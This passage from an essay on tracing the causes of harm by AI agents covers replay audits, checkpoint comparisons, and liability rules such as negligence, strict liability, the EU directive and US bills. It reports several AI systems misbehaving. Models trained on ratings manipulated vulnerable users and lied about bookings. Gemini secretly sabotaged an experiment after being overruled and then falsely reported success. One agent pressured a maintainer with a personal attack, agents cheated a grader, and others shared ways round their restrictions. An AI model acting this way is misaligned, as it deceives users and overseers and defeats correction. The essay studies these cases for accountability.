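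An average can easily hide harmful behaviour toward a small group of susceptible users. If 2% of users are susceptible, an auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none that involve them. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as it had before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even at up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking conversations, though, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to catch.

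The study used only simulated users, which is an obvious weakness. The researchers admit that their advice scenario was unrealistic, and they chose all four situations because they expected trouble there. They reply that the method needs only a small minority of real users to behave like the simulated ones, which is plausible. They also cite a separate study of real people, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. About five months later, GPT-4o became a milder example in a real product. This evidence does not show that a deployed model has learned to single out vulnerable users, but a developer that trains on ratings can no longer call the possibility unforeseeable.

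The model's own explanations were not much help in finding the source. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They call this *motivated reasoning*, but could not tell whether it reflected how the model had reached its answer. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Bronson Schoen of the safety organisation Apollo Research, discusses later work in which such reasoning became more common as a model's incentives moved further from its stated values. A written plan to deceive is still worth investigating, but a harmless-looking explanation does little to rule out a harmful cause.

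### Replays and checkpoints

Auditors can learn more by changing something and watching what the agent does. This is easier in several respects than auditing a feed. A complete log of an agent's work contains its instructions, memory, messages and tool outputs. An investigator can load the log up to the moment before the harmful act and let the agent continue, just as counterfactual bots copy a real user's history and then follow a rule. Because a language model's output is partly random, the investigator repeats this many times to measure how often the harmful act recurs. She also has to simulate the tools, because an agent that departs from the log will request things the log does not contain, and with real tools it could repeat actions such as sending emails.

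Lynch and colleagues repeated a fixed starting scenario in this way, though theirs was fictional. An agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment, and its managers had overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would do nothing, then reported success. It interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in eight more. Ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, and an eleventh interfered secretly once in 20. Since all the models faced the same scenario, the instructions alone do not explain Gemini's behaviour. But with only 20 runs, Gemini's true rate of secret interference could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. The researchers had also refined the scenario on Gemini and one other model, so it may have been especially likely to bring out Gemini's faults.

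Unlike a YouTube audit, a replay can give misleading results if the model recognises the test and behaves differently than it would in real use. Gemini remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so there is no clear sign that the suspicion affected its behaviour.

To test whether the instructions caused an act, the investigator can randomly assign different instructions to different replays. The investigator can use simulated customers, like the AI-driven accounts that Morosini and colleagues ran on X, to expose every version of the agent to the same customer behaviour.

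To find out whether a stage of training caused the act, the investigator compares *checkpoints*, copies of the model that the developer saved before and after that stage. In June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers made a related comparison. They took versions of two Gemini models that had only learned from text, fine-tuned them on example answers, and compared them with the finished products, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The two sets behaved very similarly in moral dilemmas, in responses to dangerous requests and in how often they cheated on a programming task, so reinforcement learning seems to have contributed little to these behaviours in the two models. The researchers had expected otherwise, and they warn against applying the result to other developers' models. Their finding doesn't contradict Williams and colleagues, who trained with a different reward, but it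 shows why investigators should test the model involved before blaming its reinforcement learning.

Developers can also keep a comparison group on the old model in an A/B test, but the test will only show changes in what it measures. OpenAI's test of GPT-4o had no good measure of flattery.

### The agent that oversold insurance

In a hypothetical case, an insurer uses an agent to sell policies on its website. The agent persuades Marta, who rents a small flat, to buy cover for a garden, a boat and a holiday home. The developer had trained the model partly on customers' ratings. The insurer's instructions tell the agent to mention premium cover, and its memory contains a note that Marta worries about accidents. Investigators replay the conversation from the point where she asks for a recommendation, 100 times unchanged and 100 times with each of three changes.

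| Version | Times it oversold, out of 100 | Reduction | Plausible range for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 40 | | |
| Neutral instructions | 38 | 2 | −12 to 16 |
| Blank memory | 35 | 5 | −8 to 18 |
| Checkpoint before feedback training | 6 | 34 | 23 to 45 |

Without the training on ratings, at most 6 of every 100 conversations would have ended in overselling, so at least 34 of the 40 bad outcomes, or 85%, depended on that training. If the replays match Marta's situation well, the older model quite likely would not have oversold to her, though nobody can be certain about one conversation.

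The evidence about the instructions and the memory is much weaker. Either could have had no effect or could account for more than a third of the overselling. The investigators would need about 1,500 replays of each version to reliably detect a real reduction of five percentage points. They should also test removing both the premium-cover instruction and the note about accidents at once. If each can prompt the agent to push extra cover, removing one would make little difference while the other remained, just as removing one of two boosts leaves the owner's post at the top of the feed.

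The checkpoint test also doesn't show that customers are to blame. The feedback training combined their ratings with the developer's decision to reward those ratings, and possibly with other simultaneous changes. The developer could separate these effects by retraining the older checkpoint twice, once without the ratings and once with ratings that customers gave a year later, after they had tried to make a claim. The investigators should also check that the older model can sell suitable policies. If it seldom completes any sale, its figure of 6 may reflect incompetence more than honesty.

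All four versions used the same tool to look up policies. Suppose the insurer had set that tool to list the most expensive policies first. The older model oversold only six times with this list, so the list alone was not enough to cause most of the harm. But the newer model might have oversold only ten times with a fair list, in which case the insurer's tool and the developer's training would both have been necessary for most of it.

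The replays also don't show what the developer or the insurer intended. The developer may have seen overselling in its own tests and released the model anyway, or may never have tested it on sales. The insurer may have chosen this model because it sold more in a trial, without checking what it sold. As with the hypothetical firms Alder and Birch, an investigator could tell these cases apart only from internal records.

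### Rare acts, moving baselines and agents in groups

Marta's agent oversold often enough for 100 replays to be useful. If an agent does something terrible once in 10,000 conversations, investigators need about 30,000 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Starting each replay just before the act makes the act more frequent, but it keeps everything before that point fixed, and the cause may lie there.

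Sometimes an investigator has only one event to study. Lynch and colleagues mention an agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. To replay the event, an investigator would need the agent's instructions, memory and log from whoever was running it, and that person might have deleted them or have good reason not to share them.

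Agents also lack an obvious baseline like the newest-first feed. Marta's agent could be compared with an earlier model, a rival's model, a web page listing prices, or a human salesperson. If human sellers oversell to 50 customers in 100, the agent's 40 looks like an improvement, even though the developer's training raised it from 6. Even "neutral instructions" are a choice. Many people would consider it neutral to tell the agent to explain every option, or to find the cheapest suitable policy, but the two instructions could give different results.

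The model may also have changed by the time anyone investigates. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each of which could combine many small adjustments. It did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it later said its release notes had included too little information. An outsider who noticed the flattery could not have known which changes to test. If a developer deletes an old checkpoint, nobody, including the developer, can compare it with later versions.

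Agents that work together cause interference, as Twitter users did when they reposted things from ranked feeds. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 100 Gemini agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures under instructions not to cheat. One agent found a way to trick the grader, and the trick spread through the group in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating. An investigator who replayed one of the later cheaters without the other agents' messages might find that it never cheated, and wrongly conclude that its training was not at fault. Replaying the whole group with some messages blocked would be a better test, but it would take much more compute.

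The group of agents involved can be hard even to identify. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki from agents that described themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to read the internet without writing to it, but they found a way to write and used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. A fault in a safeguard, habits from training and the other agents' posts may all have been necessary for this behaviour, and part of the evidence was on a website that OpenAI did not run.

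The developer, however, holds most of the evidence. Outsiders can vary what they ask a public model, and sometimes its instructions, but normally only the developer can compare checkpoints, rerun a stage of training or inspect the ratings. Google, OpenAI and xAI each chose what to publish about their own incidents, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o omits the data needed to check it. After the wiki incident, according to Clark, OpenAI said it was working on a framework for when and how to share such cases. The framework would be far more useful for tracing causes if it also required the company to keep the logs and checkpoints and let independent investigators run the replays.

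## Liability rules for AI agents

The liability rule determines how much an injured person needs the developer's logs and old checkpoints. For example, an insurer's agent sold the tenant Marta cover for a boat she does not have. To win, she would need the companies' internal records under some rules, but little more than a copy of her conversation with the agent under others.

### One claim under four rules

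*Intent-based* rules, such as the law of fraud, require proof that somebody intended the harm or knew about it. *Negligence* requires that the defendant failed to take a reasonable precaution against a harm they could have foreseen. *Product liability* requires a defect in the product. *Strict liability*, in its purest form, requires only that the system caused the harm.

| Rule | What Marta must prove | Most useful evidence | Her prospects |
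|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The insurer or developer wanted overselling or knew of it | Staff messages, results of sales tests | Poor without internal records |
| Negligence | One of them could have foreseen overselling and prevented it at reasonable cost | Published research, the price of a precaution | Fairly good |
| Product liability | The agent was defective | A comparison with the older checkpoint | Good if the older model can sell suitable policies |
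| Strict liability | The agent's advice led her to buy the cover | The log of her conversation | Very good |

The table assumes that every rule covers purely financial losses like Marta's. In practice, negligence and product liability often do not.

Fraud would be the hardest claim to prove. The insurer told the agent to mention premium cover, but replaying the conversation cannot show whether a manager wrote that instruction to trick tenants or just to advertise.

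For negligence, American courts often use a test that goes back to the judge Learned Hand in 1947. In its modern form, leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose the agent talks to 10,000 tenants like Marta each year, and each tenant who buys useless cover loses $300. At the logged rate of 40 in 100, the yearly harm is $1.2 million. The checkpoint from before the feedback training oversold to 6 in 100, and at that rate the harm would be $180,000. If the developer could have got the same improvement by spending $200,000 on sales tests and retraining, it was probably careless not to. A court would be unlikely to demand that a person review every conversation, because at $150 each the reviews would cost $1.5 million, more than the harm itself.

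The developer would also have trouble calling the harm unforeseeable, given the published simulations of training on ratings. The insurer could more plausibly say that it had bought a finished model and trusted it, but it could have reviewed a sample of the agent's sales.

Product liability concerns what the companies sold rather than what they did. In many American states, Marta would have to show that a practical alternative design would have been safer, and the older checkpoint is an obvious candidate. She would not have to explain why the training had changed the model. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would take a similar approach at the federal level by making developers liable for defective design and failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary.

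Under strict liability, it doesn't matter whether the overselling came from the ratings, the instructions or a list that put the most expensive policies first. Marta still has to show that she would not have bought the boat cover without the overselling, which is easy because she doesn't own a boat.

### The responsibility gap

Strict liability appeals to many people because they doubt that anybody can be at fault for what a learning machine does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the classic argument for this doubt in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally blame a manufacturer for a machine's faults and an operator for misusing it. But if a machine changes its behaviour by learning from its surroundings, the manufacturer cannot predict what it will do, and the operator may be unable to step in. Matthias concluded that nobody then has enough control over the machine's actions to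 take responsibility for them. He argued that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

One reply is that releasing a system is itself an act, and the people who release it know that they cannot predict what it will do. Someone who lets a half-trained guard dog loose in a playground can foresee that it will bite a child, even without knowing which one. Although Marta's insurer did not control the agent's sentences, it controlled what the agent could sell and to whom, so it could have blocked boat cover for customers who had not mentioned a boat.

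This reply seems right for most real cases, but not all. If a developer tested an agent thoroughly, limited its tools and watched it closely, and the agent still did something terrible that no expert had imagined, probably nobody would be to blame. But the same is true of some accidents with medicines and bridges, and the law can compensate a victim without finding anyone blameworthy.

Another reply is that courts do not need to find intentions in the machine or in the people behind it. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that courts should hold AI programs to objective standards of conduct, and hold the people and companies that use them responsible for breaches, much as employers are responsible for their staff. By such a standard, recommending boat insurance to a tenant without a boat is unreasonable, even if half of human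 sellers do it.

This works less well where the law depends on a state of mind. One version is to ask whether a human who did the same things would have broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* objects that AI agents may "think" and "act" very differently from humans, which makes the comparison hard. Suppose Marta's agent told her that her landlord required garden cover. A human who said so knowing it was false would be committing fraud, but a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to whether it "knew". To get round this, the legal scholar Ramakrishnan suggests that the victim should be able to take a negligence claim to a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model's behaviour closely resembles an intentional wrong or a crime, or plainly falls short of what people can expect of a safe system. Courts already allow something similar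 in product liability when a product plainly malfunctions.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the legislature passed as Assembly Bill 316, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LegiScan's *CA AB316* records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0 in September 2025. The ban took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which describes it as narrow. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the state's labour federation among the supporters and the California Chamber of Commerce among the opponents.

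The law does not make anyone strictly liable, so Marta would still need a claim under some other rule, such as negligence. Defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The insurer could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, although it could not argue that the agent acted on its own. The foreseeability defence restates most of Matthias's argument. A model bill from the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) would also rule out the defence that a model acted "unexpectedly or contrary to its design".

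### Products that keep learning

The European Union has dealt with learning systems by updating its law on defective products. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, the new Product Liability Directive entered into force on December 8, 2024, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024) explains that the new directive expressly covers software, including online services and AI systems.

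A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, listed "any ability to continue to learn after deployment" among the factors a court should weigh. The final text, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), adds the ability to acquire new features to that list. Its preamble says a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour.

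A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. That defence fails if the defect came from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. For example, if a heating agent learns a family's habits and later lets the pipes freeze and burst, a manufacturer that still controlled the software could not avoid liability by proving that the agent worked well when sold. If continued learning substantially changes a product, the preamble treats the changed version as a new product from the date of the change.

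A manufacturer can still argue that a defect was unforeseeable, but the test is much stricter. It must show that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, and member states may restrict even this defence. Birch, the hypothetical firm that never studied its own feed, could not rely on its ignorance if researchers elsewhere knew how to find the problem.

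The directive would not help Marta because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss. She would have to rely on contract law or on the rules for selling insurance. In the EU, those rules require any policy a seller proposes to match the customer's demands and needs, regardless of how the seller chose it.

### Unintended acts against third parties

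In the United States, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline of a broader rule, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19, 2026. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the sponsors promise incident reporting, civil penalties and a federal minimum that states can exceed. Targeted News Service carried their announcement of the draft text on December 2. The text is a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment, and is not law.

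In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that the draft would hold developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties". A lack of intent would no longer protect the developer, which is almost the reverse of an intent-based rule. The draft has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

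The rule could still lead to arguments about attribution, because it depends on who counts as a third party and what counts as intended. Marta might count as a third party, because the developer's customer is the insurer, or as a user, because she talked to the agent herself. If the insurer had wanted tenants to buy useless cover, the developer could argue that the overselling was intended, though not by the developer. A court would then have to separate the effect of the insurer's instructions from the effect of the training. The rule is easier to apply when an agent hacks a company that has no connection to the agent.

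Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a separate draft proposal, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by their AI agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

### The case against strict liability

Strict liability makes a careful developer pay for harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. The developer will pass some of that cost on to customers and may drop some products. The Institute for Law & AI, which favours strict liability for frontier developers, calls the threat to innovation the strongest argument against it. The institute answers that developers would pay only for harm they cause, so a system that does more good than harm should still be worth building.

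That answer holds only if developers can charge for enough of the benefit their agents provide. Suppose an agent helps people apply for disability benefits. Each year it is worth $100 million to users beyond what they pay, earns the developer $20 million, and does $30 million of harm through bad advice. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million a year and might withdraw an agent that leaves society $90 million better off. The developer could raise its prices instead, and users would still come out well ahead, but people applying for disability benefits may not be able to afford the increase. The objection is therefore serious for cheap or free products with wide benefits, but fairly weak for an agent that sells insurance at a profit.

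Another consideration is who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. If Marta's insurer could reorder its list of policies for $5,000, a rule that makes only the developer pay gives the insurer little reason to do it. The strict liability bill summarised by the Future of Life Institute exempts deployers and end users, and voids contracts that would pass a frontier developer's liability on to others. The bill covers catastrophic harm, which the developer is probably best placed to prevent. The exemption would be a mistake for everyday harm that depends on how a firm has set up its agent.

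Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken every reasonable precaution pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no financial reason to use a risky agent less often. Strict liability gives it one. The case for strict liability is strongest when an agent injures a stranger who never chose to deal with it and could not have prevented the harm.

### Records, auditors and warnings

Under any rule except the strictest, a claim will often fail if nobody has kept the evidence. The replays in Marta's case required a complete log, but text takes up little storage, and a million conversations of about 20 kilobytes each fit in 20 gigabytes. The logs also contain private information, such as Marta's worry about accidents, so companies should restrict who can read them.

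Deciding how long to keep the logs is harder. Marta may not discover that her cover is useless until she makes a claim years later. The EU directive generally gives people three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the right normally expires ten years after the product went on the market. A company that deleted its logs after six months would destroy most of the evidence before anyone asked for it.

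Developers should also keep dated checkpoints from before and after each training stage, and a record of which version each customer used. The comparison that exposed Marta's agent would have been impossible without them. The dates also matter legally because an agent that changed substantially after December 9, 2026 may come under the new European rules even if an earlier version did not.

A comparison group that stays on the old version for a few weeks can reveal effects that replays with simulated customers miss. The company needs a rule for ending the comparison if the old version turns out to be clearly more harmful. Otherwise it would be knowingly keeping a safer version from those customers, which is what made TikTok's withheld safeguard so troubling.

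Outside auditors will need access to these records and models, and they will get some form of it. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors, and that the SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside the companies.

These records can also be used to sue the company that keeps them, which gives it a reason to keep fewer. The European directive counters this by letting a court presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to obey an order to disclose relevant evidence. The RISE Act, proposed in the United States in 2025, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how their models worked, while doctors and lawyers who used the models would stay liable to their clients. VentureBeat reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cautioned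 that a company could accept liability and keep its specifications secret. The European approach seems better for victims because a company gains nothing by withholding evidence.

Warnings need a separate rule. When an auditor or employee reports a harm with evidence, the company could have a fixed period to repair it, test it or explain in writing why it will do neither. If the company did nothing, a court could treat it as having known about the harm from the end of that period. This rule would have established early what Facebook knew about its angry emoji. The period should start only if the warning includes some evidence, because otherwise a large company would spend its time answering guesses.

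### Sharing the cost and repairing the agent

Even if Marta can recover her money without proving whose fault it was, the companies still have to divide the loss among themselves. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute, on product liability, would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, so Marta could collect the full amount from any one of them. Each company's final share would depend on how much it contributed to the harm.

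To estimate those contributions, investigators would test every combination of the causes. Suppose the insurer's tool listed the most expensive policies first, and the replays gave these results:

| Model | Fair list | Most expensive first |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback training | 4 in 100 oversold | 6 in 100 oversold |
| After feedback training | 10 in 100 oversold | 40 in 100 oversold |

Four of the 40 bad sales would have happened anyway. Of the other 36, the training adds 6 if it comes first and 34 if it comes after the list, for an average of 20. The list adds 2 if it comes first and 30 if it comes after the training, for an average of 16. If the total compensation is $1 million, the Shapley value assigns $500,000 to the training and $400,000 to the list. The remaining $100,000 is for the four sales that neither change caused, so it needs a separate rule. A court could also change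 the shares, for example if the insurer had arranged the list that way knowing what effect it would have.

Attribution matters as much for repair. Under strict liability, the companies learn how much the overselling costs them but not which part of the system to change. With the figures above, making the list fair would prevent 30 of the 40 bad sales for $5,000, so the insurer should do that at once. Retraining the model would prevent 34 and cost far more, but it would also protect the customers of every other firm that uses it.
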